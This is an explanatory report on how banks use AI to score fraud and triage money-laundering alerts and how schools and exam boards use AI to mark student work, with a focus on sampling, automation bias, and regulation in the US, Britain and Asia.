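When a bank misses a fraud, the victim usually notices the missing money and complains, but nobody complains when it wrongly clears a money launderer. Software decides most cases of suspected payment fraud within milliseconds, and people review a small share. Money-laundering alerts instead wait in a queue, where AI now ranks them, closes some and drafts the investigator's report.

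### How a payment is checked for fraud

1. A customer taps a card or orders a transfer. The system collects details such as the amount, the device and the account's recent history.
2. A model scores the risk that the payment is fraudulent. The bank may add rules of its own, such as a limit on transfers to a new payee.
3. The system approves payments with low scores and declines those with very high scores. For those in between, it may ask the customer to confirm the payment or send it to an analyst.
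4. The analyst approves the payment, blocks it or passes it to a senior colleague, who may call the customer.
5. If a fraudulent payment gets through, the customer disputes it, often weeks later, and the bank records it as fraud.

The thresholds in the third step determine how many cases people review. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) gives figures for a large online merchant that used the same procedure as banks. Its model scored purchases from 0 to 1,000. The merchant automatically approved the 82.1% that scored below 500 and declined the 3.2% that scored above 617. Analysts reviewed most of the remaining 15%, plus some purchases flagged by the merchant's own rules.

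A large bank could not review nearly as many. If it handled a million card payments a day and analysts reviewed 150,000 of them at 51 seconds each, the reviews would take more than 2,100 hours a day. Reviewers therefore have no chance to correct most of the model's errors. Fraud with a low score goes through, and a genuine customer with a very high score has to complain.

### How a money-laundering alert is cleared

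1. Monitoring software compares transactions with known patterns, such as repeated cash deposits just under the $10,000 at which US banks must report them, and raises an alert.
2. A model scores the alert. The bank may use the score to order the queue, or to close low-scoring alerts automatically.
3. An analyst compares the activity with what the bank knows about the customer, and closes the alert or opens a case.
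4. An investigator follows the money through linked accounts and decides whether it looks suspicious.
5. If it does, the bank sends the authorities a suspicious activity report, which includes a written narrative. US banks normally have 30 days to file after detecting the facts behind it.

Language models can help with the last four steps. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) proposes that a model triage anti-money-laundering (AML) alerts using evidence retrieved from the bank's records, with checks on whether its recommendation changes when the facts do. Investigators have traditionally written the narratives by hand, which *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) describes as slow, subjective and inconsistent. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) presents a group of AI agents that draft the narrative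 and another agent that checks the draft before an investigator edits it.

An investigator can check such a draft against the transaction records. As with clinical notes, however, it is hard to notice when the draft omits something, such as an innocent explanation or a linked account. Closing alerts automatically is riskier than drafting, because no one reads the alert.

### How many alerts are false

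In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large US banks, 19 institutions said they had reviewed about 16 million money-laundering alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Suppliers of monitoring software often say that 85% to 95% of alerts are false. The banks' counts are better evidence, because the suppliers sell products meant to reduce false alerts and so have an interest in a high figure.

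The other 96% of alerts were not necessarily false. Several alerts can lead to one report, so more than 4% of alerts may have contributed to one. Some of the alerts that led nowhere must have concerned real launderers whom investigators failed to recognise. But a report records only a suspicion, and banks have good reason to file when in doubt because regulators punish them for failing to report. Among the institutions that kept track, law enforcement followed up a median of 4% of reports. A report can still be useful years later, but the bank rarely hears about it.

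The share of alerts that analysts confirm also depends on how many alerts the bank chooses to raise. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people who let criminals move money through their accounts. Analysts confirmed 61% of the alerts from the rules that this system replaced. A bank could get a similar rate for other kinds of laundering by raising alerts only in blatant cases, but it would miss many more launderers.

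### What a sample of closed alerts can show

Suppose a bank has 100,000 alerts, of which 5,000 are true, meaning that a competent investigator with enough time would report them. The AI closes 60,000 alerts, including 100 of the true ones.

| | Alerts | True alerts | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed by the AI | 60,000 | 100 | 0.17% |
| Sent to investigators | 40,000 | 4,900 | 12.25% |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,000 | 5% |

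This would be an excellent result. Investigators have 60% less to read, true alerts are more than twice as common in their queue, and the AI has wrongly closed only 2% of the true alerts. But the bank can't know the figures in the third column unless people investigate some of the closed alerts.

If the bank checked a sample of 300 closed alerts, it would have a 61% chance of finding none of the 100 true ones. By the rule of three, finding none would be consistent with as many as 600 true alerts among all those closed. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 100, the bank would need to check about 1,800 closed alerts. It would find three true alerts on average, and finding three would suggest a total of between about 20 and 290.

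*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) assumes, for illustration, that an analyst takes 20 minutes to triage an alert. At that pace, the AI has saved 20,000 hours, and reviewing the larger sample would take 600 hours, or 3% of that time. The investigators should not know which alerts the AI closed, or they may simply agree with it. If they recognised only 60% of true alerts, the bank would need to sample about 3,000 alerts to have the same chance of finding a true one.

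A bank can sample more heavily from the alerts that just missed the threshold, as long as it still draws some from all the others below it. True alerts are probably most common just below the threshold, so sampling there finds more of them for the same effort. But sampling only there would miss any method of laundering that the model wrongly gives its lowest scores.

Banks also need to audit a sample of the alerts that investigators close. If investigators wrongly close 10% of the 4,900 true alerts they receive, they miss 490, almost five times as many as the AI. A bank that audits only the AI could easily blame it for most of the missed cases, or assume that the whole process works because the AI makes few errors.

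### Learning only from investigated cases

A bank learns whether an alert was true only if someone investigates it. In the example, investigators examine 40,000 alerts and the bank learns nothing new about the other 60,000. If the bank records those as innocent, its data will show that the AI missed nothing, when it missed 100 true alerts.

Retraining on these records makes the problem worse. Suppose most of the 100 involve a new method, such as moving money through accounts opened by students. The training data now contains dozens of examples of the method, all labelled innocent, so the next version of the model is likely to give such accounts lower scores. Investigators will then see fewer of them, and the bank will be less likely to notice its mistake. Leaving the closed alerts out of the training data avoids the false labels, but the model still has no examples to learn the method from.

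The labels for investigated cases are also imperfect, because they record the investigator's decision, which may have followed the AI's score. A model trained on such decisions partly learns to reproduce the earlier model's scores.

A bank also gets incomplete feedback on its payment fraud decisions, mainly about the payments it declines. Customers report most of the fraud that gets through, so the bank eventually learns about payments it wrongly approved. But a genuine customer whose payment is declined may use another card and never call, and the bank may count the declined payment as a fraud it prevented.

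Investigating a random sample of closed alerts helps with both problems because the AI's output doesn't affect which alerts are chosen. If the bank samples 1,800 of 60,000 closed alerts, each one represents about 33, and the bank can weight it accordingly when measuring or retraining the model. The bank could also contact a random sample of customers whose payments it declined.

Outside information also helps to find laundering that a model misses. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* presents its model as a way to find a small subset of cases that are very likely to be laundering. It leaves the rest to tips, intelligence from other institutions, and audits of the activity the model ranks highest. The tips and outside intelligence are better for finding the model's blind spots, because the audits start from the model's ranking.

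### Experiments with fraud analysts

Amarasinghe and colleagues tested three professional fraud analysts on past purchases from the online merchant, all with scores in the range that the merchant normally sent to people. About 15% were fraudulent. The analysts first saw only the details of each purchase, then also the model's score, and finally also an explanation of which details had raised or lowered the score. Three common methods generated the explanations, and the analysts judged 500 purchases under each condition.

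| What the analysts saw | Frauds caught | Genuine purchases flagged as fraud | Accuracy | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details | 48.6% | 18.7% | 76.6% | 79 |
| Details and score | 49.3% | 12.0% | 82.2% | 51 |
| Score and TreeSHAP explanation | 38.4% | 10.6% | 81.9% | 67 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter explanation | 40.5% | 12.1% | 80.9% | 66 |
| Score and LIME explanation | 38.7% | 8.0% | 83.2% | 58 |

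The score helped analysts work faster and raise fewer false alarms, but they still missed half the fraud. The researchers suggest that the model was picking up the same signals as the analysts, in which case the score would add little to what they already knew. Accuracy is a poor measure of how much fraud analysts catch. Because 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, an analyst who approved all of them would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts were under any of these conditions.

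The researchers therefore also measured the revenue lost through wrong decisions. They assumed that missing a fraud cost the merchant three times the purchase's value, and that blocking a genuine purchase cost 0.8 times its value. The score made no significant difference to lost revenue, since most of the gain came from blocking fewer genuine purchases, the less costly error.

Explanations made the analysts slower without improving their decisions. The share of fraud they caught was about ten percentage points lower with explanations than with the score alone, but the difference was not statistically significant, and each condition had only about 75 frauds. Yet analysts said they were sure of as many as 36% of their decisions with an explanation, compared with 24% with the score alone. A bank that asked its analysts whether explanations helped would probably get a misleading answer.

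In an earlier experiment with the same merchant and analysts, the analysts did worse when they could see the score (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021, *How can I choose an explainer?*). Their accuracy was 62% with purchase details alone and 51% once they could see the score (p = 0.08), and the share of fraud they caught fell from 36% to 25%. Half the purchases in that test were fraudulent, far more than the analysts were used to, and each of these two conditions had only 200 purchases. The later experiment is the better guide because it used the real fraud rate and larger samples. Both experiments had only three analysts, who saw the conditions in roughly the same order each time, so practice may explain some of the differences.

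These experiments didn't measure how well investigators handle money-laundering alerts, which take longer and have no customer to confirm the answer. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports a 2026 survey in which Wolters Kluwer, a supplier of compliance software, asked 230 US bank professionals to name the greatest human-centred risk to their AI safety framework. Automation bias came first with 34%, ahead of misaligned incentives with 27%. Elaine Duffus of Wolters Kluwer points out that the two are hard to separate, because people whose employer rewards speed will probably defer to the AI. The survey measures bankers' concern, and they may know no better than anyone else how often their reviewers miss errors.

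### What banks report about their own systems

HSBC said in 2024 that an AI system it had developed with Google found two to four times as much suspicious activity as its previous system, with 60% fewer false alarms. If the old system had raised 5,000 true alerts and 95,000 false ones, the new one would raise at least 10,000 true alerts and 38,000 false ones. This implies that the old system missed at least half of what the new one can find. HSBC's figures don't show how much the new one still misses.

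Researchers tested a machine-learning model on data from DNB, Norway's largest bank. According to *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review of compliance technology, the model reduced manual reviews by 51% and detected 80% of suspicious cases. Missing a fifth of suspicious cases would be a serious drawback, even with half the work. In the example above, the bank would miss 1,000 true alerts instead of 100. The 80% is also a share of only the suspicious cases the bank knew about, so it excludes any that its earlier methods never found.

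In a rare comparison from live use, the money-mule system ran for one month with three full-time analysts. Monthly alerts rose from 211 under the old rules to 302, and the share that analysts confirmed rose from 61% to over 89%. Confirmed alerts therefore roughly doubled, from about 129 to 269, while rejected alerts fell from about 82 to 33.

But the analysts also received an AI-written narrative about each account, which they said made triage easier. A fluent explanation of why someone looks like a money mule could make an analyst more likely to confirm the alert, whether or not it is true. A second analyst could test this by judging some of the same accounts without the narrative. The alerts do have some independent support, because analysts noted that accounts with weaker evidence often showed harmful activity within a few weeks. But the trial lasted only a month, and the confirmation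 rate doesn't measure how many mules the system missed.

### Enforcement cases

U.S. Bank's is the case most relevant to AI triage, though it didn't depend on an AI error. In 2018, the bank agreed to pay $613 million in penalties, partly because it had capped its monitoring software's alerts at the number its staff could handle. The bank had tested samples of transactions just below the cut-off, and in one year between 30% and 80% of those it reviewed led to a suspicious activity report. Managers responded by ending the tests. When the bank later re-examined six months of transactions without the limits, it raised 24,179 more alerts and filed 2,121 more reports. This was about one report for every 11 alerts, a higher rate than the large banks in the 2018 survey got from the alerts they reviewed.

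U.S. Bank had the evidence that a sample of discarded alerts is supposed to provide, and it showed a serious problem. A bank that uses AI to cut its queue could also set the threshold for closing alerts to fit the number of staff it has. Sampling is therefore useful only if someone has the authority to lower the threshold and the budget to investigate the extra alerts.

TD Bank left 92% of its transaction volume, a total of $18.3 trillion, unmonitored for more than six years, according to the US Justice Department. The bank pleaded guilty in 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion. No reviewer or alert-scoring model could have made up for the gap, because unmonitored transactions raise no alerts. Sampling closed alerts would not have revealed it either. Auditors would have had to sample transactions that raised no alert, as some lawyers sample the documents that their search terms exclude.

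Firms can also review alerts too late or fail to act on them adequately. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, agreed to a $100 million settlement with New York's financial regulator in 2023 after its backlog of unreviewed alerts passed 100,000. In Britain, NatWest pleaded guilty in 2021 over a jewellery business that had deposited about £365 million, and a court fined the bank £264.8 million. Staff had raised concerns and the monitoring system had produced alerts, but the bank did not act on them adequately. The system had also recorded some cash deposits as cheques, which carry less risk of laundering.

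The authorities did not blame a machine-learning model for wrongly closing alerts in any of these cases. This is only slightly reassuring, because banks have not been closing alerts with AI for long and most of these failures took years to come to light. The cases do show that long queues and tight budgets cause failures even without AI. A good model could relieve some of that pressure.

### Customers wrongly blocked

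A false alarm can leave a customer unable to pay rent. At the rates found by Amarasinghe and colleagues, analysts who saw the score would stop 74 frauds and wrongly flag 102 genuine purchases in every 1,000 purchases, while analysts without it would stop 73 and wrongly flag 159. The merchant's cost formula counts a blocked customer mainly as a lost sale and a risk of losing future business. It leaves out the harm to the customer, who may need the purchase urgently.

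During the pandemic, Bank of America distributed unemployment benefits on prepaid cards for several US states, amid a wave of fraud. Regulators found that in late 2020 it had replaced reasonable investigations with an automatic filter that froze accounts, and that customers then struggled to get them unfrozen. The regulators fined the bank $225 million in 2022. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau described the filter as a simple set of flags, so this was not a failure of machine learning, but the bank had removed the people who might have noticed that a claim was genuine.

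Customers who lose an account over suspected money laundering have more trouble contesting the closure. US banks are not allowed to reveal that they have filed a suspicious activity report, so a customer may get no useful explanation and have nothing specific to dispute. This confidentiality protects investigations, but it also deprives the bank of corrections from the person who knows the facts best. The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) lists a September joint statement on how the confidentiality affects what banks tell customers.

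Since October 2024, banks in Britain have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than before while they investigate. A delay does less harm than a refusal, and it gives an analyst time to call the customer. It works less well when the payment is urgent, such as one for a house purchase due to complete that afternoon.

### The 2026 change in US supervision

From 2011, under guidance known as SR 11-7, US regulators expected banks to test and monitor the models behind important decisions. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026) also supersedes a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering.

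OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that the new guidance does not set enforceable standards and that banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. A statistical model that ranks money-laundering alerts can therefore fall within the guidance, but the simple rules that raise many of those alerts and a language model that closes them do not.

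Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the agencies expect the new guidance to matter most for banks with over $30 billion in assets, compared with $1 billion before. The agencies did not replace the 2021 statement, which had addressed duplicate testing and rapid updates of money-laundering systems. They also dropped the detailed discussion of override analysis, in which a bank examines how often people overrule a model and whether they are right to. Few other parts of the old guidance concerned the quality of human review. Banks may still analyse overrides, and stopping would be a mistake.

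After the change, the law still requires banks to monitor for money laundering and report suspicious activity. The agencies can still act against violations and unsafe practices that result from poor model management.

### The case for flexibility and the case against

Orrick notes that, according to the industry, examiners had applied the old guidance more rigidly than the agencies intended, especially at small banks. A bank that has to complete a long validation before each update may keep an outdated model while criminals change their methods. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* credits the new guidance with recognising the risk of not using models, and argues that the technology is changing too fast for a fixed framework. That risk is real for money laundering because, without a good model, staff may not have time to review the queue of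 alerts.

The industry had asked for less than it received. In its October 2025 submission to the White House science office, the Consumer Bankers Association said that clarifying the old guidance would make it easier to adopt AI, but that the guidance still provided "an effective foundation" for managing model risk (CBA, 2025).

The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that rules built for statistical models fit language models badly, but objects that the agencies removed the old framework for such systems without replacing it. Examiners can still ask a bank how it tests its AI and who challenges the results, so the bank has to guess what answer will satisfy them.

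Both sides have a point, but the case for flexibility is stronger for some uses than for others. A bank can reasonably experiment with a language model that drafts reports if an investigator checks them against the records. But if an AI agent closes 60,000 alerts without anyone reading them, the bank needs to check a sample of those alerts, however fast the technology is changing. The agencies could have asked for this without specifying anything about the model.

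### What has followed

In April, the agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI. On July 9, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and it does not appear to have come out by early December.

In June 2026, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* reported that examiners had begun asking about AI during routine bank examinations. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that by October three top US regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems.

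State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have gone further. In September, their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The same month, state attorneys general urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies on agentic AI (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat also wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

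The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4 with a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). The title is the Trump administration's new name for AI in general. The framework mainly concerns the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out, and it includes fraud detection among the uses it covers. Examiners are to give more weight to the consequences of a failure than to the sophistication of the technology. For example, a simple agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts (OCC, 2026). By the same reasoning, an agent that closes alerts needs more scrutiny than one that writes narratives.

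According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework's definition of a human on the loop includes the authority and practical ability to intervene. This would exclude a supervisor who has a dashboard but no time to act on it. Under the framework, banks may also monitor rare events that could cause serious harm, as well as average performance. Reviewing a sample of discarded alerts is one way to do this. But the framework sets no enforceable standards, so examiners can ask for such evidence but cannot cite the framework to require it.

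### Supervisors in Britain and Asia

The Bank of England's principles for model risk management took effect in May 2024. They apply to banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements, and they cover AI models as well as other kinds. The Financial Conduct Authority, which enforces British rules on money laundering, has chosen to rely on its existing rules rather than write new ones for AI. The European Union's AI Act leaves fraud detection out of the high-risk category that covers credit scoring.

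Hong Kong's central bank has pushed banks towards AI. In September 2024, it told them to study whether AI could improve their monitoring of suspicious activity and to submit a plan by the end of March 2025. In November 2025, Singapore's central bank proposed guidelines that would cover all financial institutions and explicitly include generative AI and AI agents, which the US agencies left out five months later.

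## Grading student work

A wrong mark on an essay may never be discovered, because two competent teachers can disagree about what the essay deserves and the student often sees only the result. By contrast, when a bank wrongly approves a payment, the customer's complaint usually reveals the mistake within weeks. Schools, universities and exam boards differ in how much of the AI's marking a person checks, from every answer to one in ten.

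### How people and software share the marking

At the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, lecturers used AI to mark short handwritten tests in two mathematics courses. Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments*, describe the procedure:

1. Staff write a worked solution and a grading key that gives points for each step.
2. They scan the answer sheets, and software crops out everything except the student's mathematics.
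3. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, marks each answer five times. The software takes the highest mark as provisional and flags answers where the five marks differ widely.
4. A person looks at the answer, the five marks and the model's reasoning, and accepts or changes the provisional mark.
5. Teaching assistants mark a random subset without seeing the AI's marks.

AI can also draft the comments on a student's work. Michigan Engineering's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* describes a system called FeedbackWriter. For each criterion in the marking rubric, the AI finds the relevant passages in an essay, judges whether the essay meets the criterion and drafts a comment. A teaching assistant reads the essay and can keep, edit or discard each suggestion.

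US state tests involve far more answers, and people read only some of them. In Texas, an automated engine scores all the longer written answers on the state test, STAAR, and at least 25% then go to human scorers, according to the Texas Education Agency. The engine was trained to imitate human scores using 3,000 answers that people had scored in two rounds, The Texas Tribune (2024) reported. The agency hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 the next year.

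### What teachers did with a wrong mark

A teacher who checks an AI's mark has to be willing to change it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this willingness in 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one piece of student work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, then gave the mark they thought it deserved.

The suggested mark was always 5, which was wrong. About half the teachers saw work with four of five answers correct, which deserved 8, and the rest saw work with one correct answer, which deserved 2. A list showed which answers were right, so teachers could work out the fair mark with simple arithmetic. The researchers also decided at random whether to tell each teacher that the suggestion came from a colleague or from an AI.

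| Suggested mark | Fair mark | Average distance from fair mark, "colleague" | Average distance from fair mark, "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 more with AI (0.10 to 0.50 more) |
| 5, too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | 0.11 less with AI (0.63 less to 0.41 more) |

With the harsh mark, teachers ended up 22% further from the fair mark when they thought the harsh mark came from an AI. That figure adjusts for differences between the teachers, such as age, subject and county. The unadjusted difference was 0.20 points, or 14%. With the lenient mark, thinking it came from an AI made no significant difference.

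Anchoring seems to have distorted marks much more than the AI label did. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been 3 points from the fair mark, and one who did the arithmetic would have given the fair mark. On average, teachers removed 54% of the harsh error when it came from a colleague and 47% when it came from an AI. They removed less of the lenient error, 36% when it came from a colleague and 40% when it came from an AI. Hiding which marks came from an AI would therefore leave a school with most of the problem.

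The size of the anchoring effect is uncertain because no group marked the work without a suggestion. Some teachers may have given a weak student more than 2 out of kindness, and several said they consider illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances when they grade. Kindness could explain part of the gap in the lenient case, but it doesn't explain well why teachers gave good work less than 8.

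The effect of the AI label on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The differences between groups are uncertain, but there is no sign that confidence with technology protects a reviewer from the effect. The researchers attribute most of the effect to how competent the teachers thought the AI was. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because teachers rated the supposed colleague as more able than the AI in both scenarios, and they gave these ratings only after choosing a mark.

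The experiment was also very different from ordinary marking. Teachers judged one exercise each in an online survey, and no real student's grade depended on their answer. Real essays don't come with a list of what is right and wrong. Goulas and colleagues note that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could make teachers rely more on the AI or think harder for themselves. Every AI suggestion was wrong, so the experiment couldn't measure how often teachers change a correct mark to a wrong one.

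*How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) is a planned follow-up trial that could fill some of these gaps. It aims to recruit 1,500 teachers, a third of whom would see no AI suggestion. Some of the suggestions would be correct, so the trial could measure how often teachers wrongly override the AI as well as how much they anchor on its grades. The trial's registry entry lists no results yet.

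### Two designs with better results

The Michigan team tested FeedbackWriter in an introductory economics course with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. Students drafted two essays and revised each after receiving feedback. The feedback came from a teaching assistant using the AI for one essay and from a teaching assistant working alone for the other. Revisions were better after the AI-assisted feedback, by roughly enough to move a student from the 50th to the 70th percentile. The AI-assisted feedback also covered more of the rubric and more often gave hints instead of answers.

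The assistants agreed with 88% of the AI's judgments and changed the other 12%. These corrections don't show how many errors got through, though Michigan Engineering presents them as a sign of how important human oversight is. If all the changes were right, the AI could have been wrong 12% of the time with every error caught, or 24% of the time with half of them caught. The trial shows that assistants with AI did better than assistants alone, but it doesn't show that their editing improved on the AI's comments, because no students received those comments unedited.

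Even so, commenting on drafts is a sensible use of AI. The assistant can see a doubtful comment next to the passage it concerns. If a bad comment gets through, the student can ignore it or ask about it before handing in the final version, whereas a wrong mark gives the student much less information to act on.

The Brussels procedure produces marks, but only for tests that together could add at most one point to an exam grade out of 20. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues compared it with marking by hand, using six experienced graders. The time saved is given as about 23% in the abstract but 16% in the introduction. Neither figure seems to include the time spent writing and revising the grading keys. The saving is modest because a person still looks at every answer. A much larger saving would be a reason to ask whether the graders were still reading the answers.

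The AI and the graders agreed about as closely as two people marking by hand, and sometimes more closely. However, the graders saw the AI's provisional mark, so anchoring could have produced some of that agreement. The last step of the procedure, in which assistants mark without seeing the AI's marks, is its most valuable safeguard because it tests agreement better.

The researchers hoped that disagreement among the model's five marks would identify its mistakes, but they found no threshold that reliably separated errors from harmless variation. A university therefore couldn't safely use disagreement to decide which answers a person should see. Many problems came from the grading key. An early key gave 4 points out of 10 for "factoring correctly", and the model awarded them for any factorisation, even one that didn't help solve the problem. Splitting the solution into small steps worth 2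 or 3 points each limited the damage from any one misreading.

Taking the highest of five marks protects students from harsh errors but lets through more lenient ones. That is reasonable for a small bonus. It would be harder to defend in an exam that ranks students for university places, where one student's undeserved points can take a place from another. The Greek results also suggest that reviewers may leave much of a lenient error uncorrected.

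### How closely AI and human marks agree

*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 studies that appeared up to August 2025. Most measures of agreement fell between 0.30 and 0.80, on scales where 1 is perfect. The studies reported their results too differently to average. Most tested GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, which are now old. Of the 65 studies, 55 concerned language learning, so the review provides little evidence of how well AI marks a history or biology essay. Agreement tended to be higher with better models, a detailed rubric and sample essays.

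The most common measure was quadratic weighted kappa. It compares the squared gaps between the AI's marks and the human marks with those you would expect if someone shuffled the AI's marks among the essays. If shuffling makes no difference, kappa is 0. Squaring makes one ten-point gap count as much as a hundred one-point gaps.

Other measures can look excellent when the marks are poor. In this invented example, a teacher and an AI mark five essays out of 100:

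| Essay | Teacher | AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 64 | +14 |
| B | 58 | 65 | +7 |
| C | 66 | 66 | 0 |
| D | 74 | 67 | −7 |
| E | 82 | 68 | −14 |
| Average | 66 | 66 | 0 |

The averages are identical, and the correlation is a perfect 1.0 because the AI puts the essays in the right order. But the average squared gap is 98, compared with 130 after shuffling, so kappa is only 1 − 98/130, or about 0.25. British universities usually give a first-class grade for 70 or more, so the teacher would award two firsts and the AI none.

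AI marks for real essays show the same squeeze towards the middle. In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 first-year bioscience essays against seven criteria. Depending on the model and the prompt, the average overall mark ranged from 3.6 points below the human average to 7.3 above it. Marks for single essays ranged from 24 points below the human mark to 21 above. An essay that a person had given 50 would get about 66 from the AI, and one given 80 would get about 67.

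Some of this narrowing may be an artefact of how the essays were marked and chosen. Only one person marked each essay, and the researchers picked essays to cover a wide range of those marks. An unusually high mark is partly due to a generous marker, so even a perfect second marker would tend to give a mark closer to the middle. But human marks would have to be almost meaningless for this to explain a gap shrinking from 30 points to one.

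When the models marked the same essay repeatedly, their overall marks typically varied by only about two points, so asking an AI to mark an essay again is a poor way to find this kind of error. Showing the models examples of human marks helped only a little. The marks bunched together most when a model marked the essays one after another in a single conversation, which is probably how many busy teachers would do it.

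*LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT and Llama models on more than 5,000 essays from public datasets. The models were too generous to short or undeveloped essays and too hard on longer ones with small errors in grammar or spelling. Their written feedback matched their marks, with more criticism where the mark was lower. A teacher who checks a mark by reading the AI's reasons may therefore find a coherent case for the wrong mark.

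None of these tests covers the leading models of late 2026, which may well mark better. Until someone tests them, a school should assume that they still give marks in too narrow a range. This also makes errors harder for reviewers to spot, because a mark of 67 looks plausible for almost any essay and wouldn't prompt a teacher to look again.

### Machine scoring of state tests

Texas has people score the answers that its automated scoring engine is likely to get wrong. According to ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, these include answers on which the engine has low confidence and answers that are blank, too short, mostly copied, off topic or in another language. They all count towards the 25% of answers that people score, so people check fewer than 25% at random.

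The Texas Education Agency's own study, *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, concluded that scoring was accurate, reliable and fair, and that every question met its performance criteria in a random sample. The engine did badly on low-confidence answers, which suggests it was sending the right ones to people. This is better evidence than most organisations have that wrong outputs reach a reviewer. But the engine can meet the criteria for a question on average and still give a few unusual answers the wrong score with high confidence, and nobody has to read those answers unless they fall in the sample.

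Dallas schools asked the state to rescore thousands of tests, and about a third received higher scores, according to Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*. Like the insurance appeals discussed earlier, the rescored tests may be a poor guide to the rest, since a district has good reason to pick answers that might gain. A judge named Brister was also unpersuaded, writing that rescoring shows whether a machine and a person agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right.'" A fairer check would have two people score a random sample without knowing the scoring engine's results. If they disagreed with each other as often as with the engine, the engine would not be the main problem.

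Scoring without the engine can also go wrong. The Texas Tribune reports that experts rescored very short typed answers in an annual review, which raised the ratings of nine schools and five districts. The agency said the engine had graded none of the answers whose scores changed.

In 2025, a technical fault led to wrong scores for about 1,400 of 750,000 essays on the Massachusetts state test, MCAS, according to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). Software scores the essays, and people also score 10% as a check. In grades 3 to 5, an essay can earn up to four points for developing its ideas and three for standard English, according to Massachusetts DESE's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*.

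A teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed that her pupils' scores didn't fit their essays. One essay had received 0 out of 7, and a district official who reread it gave it 6. The state sends schools preliminary results so that they can report problems, and the teacher reported this one during that period. The testing contractor then investigated and rescored the affected essays. The state said the fault affected one or two students in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays would average nearly ten per district.

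Only 0.19% of the scores were wrong, but the 10% check should still have come across the fault, because a random tenth of the essays would include about 140 of the 1,400 wrongly scored essays. If each had lost three points, the average score in the sample would have dropped by less than a hundredth of a point, so comparing only averages would have missed the fault. Someone who looked at every essay where the person and the software differed by four or more points would probably have found it quickly. The reports don't explain how the state used its comparisons, and the fault may have arisen after people had done their scoring.

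The Lowell official suggested that checking 10% may not be enough. Checking a larger sample would correct more essays directly, but even a 25% sample would leave about 1,050 of the 1,400 unread. It would be more useful to investigate each large gap for a common cause, then rescore every essay that cause could have affected.

### What England's exam regulator allows

Ofqual, which regulates qualifications in England, doesn't allow AI to be the only marker. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* quotes Ofqual's definition of an assessor, which begins "A person who undertakes marking". The rule also covers work that schools and colleges mark themselves. Texas and Massachusetts could not use their current methods for these qualifications, because software alone decides most of their scores.

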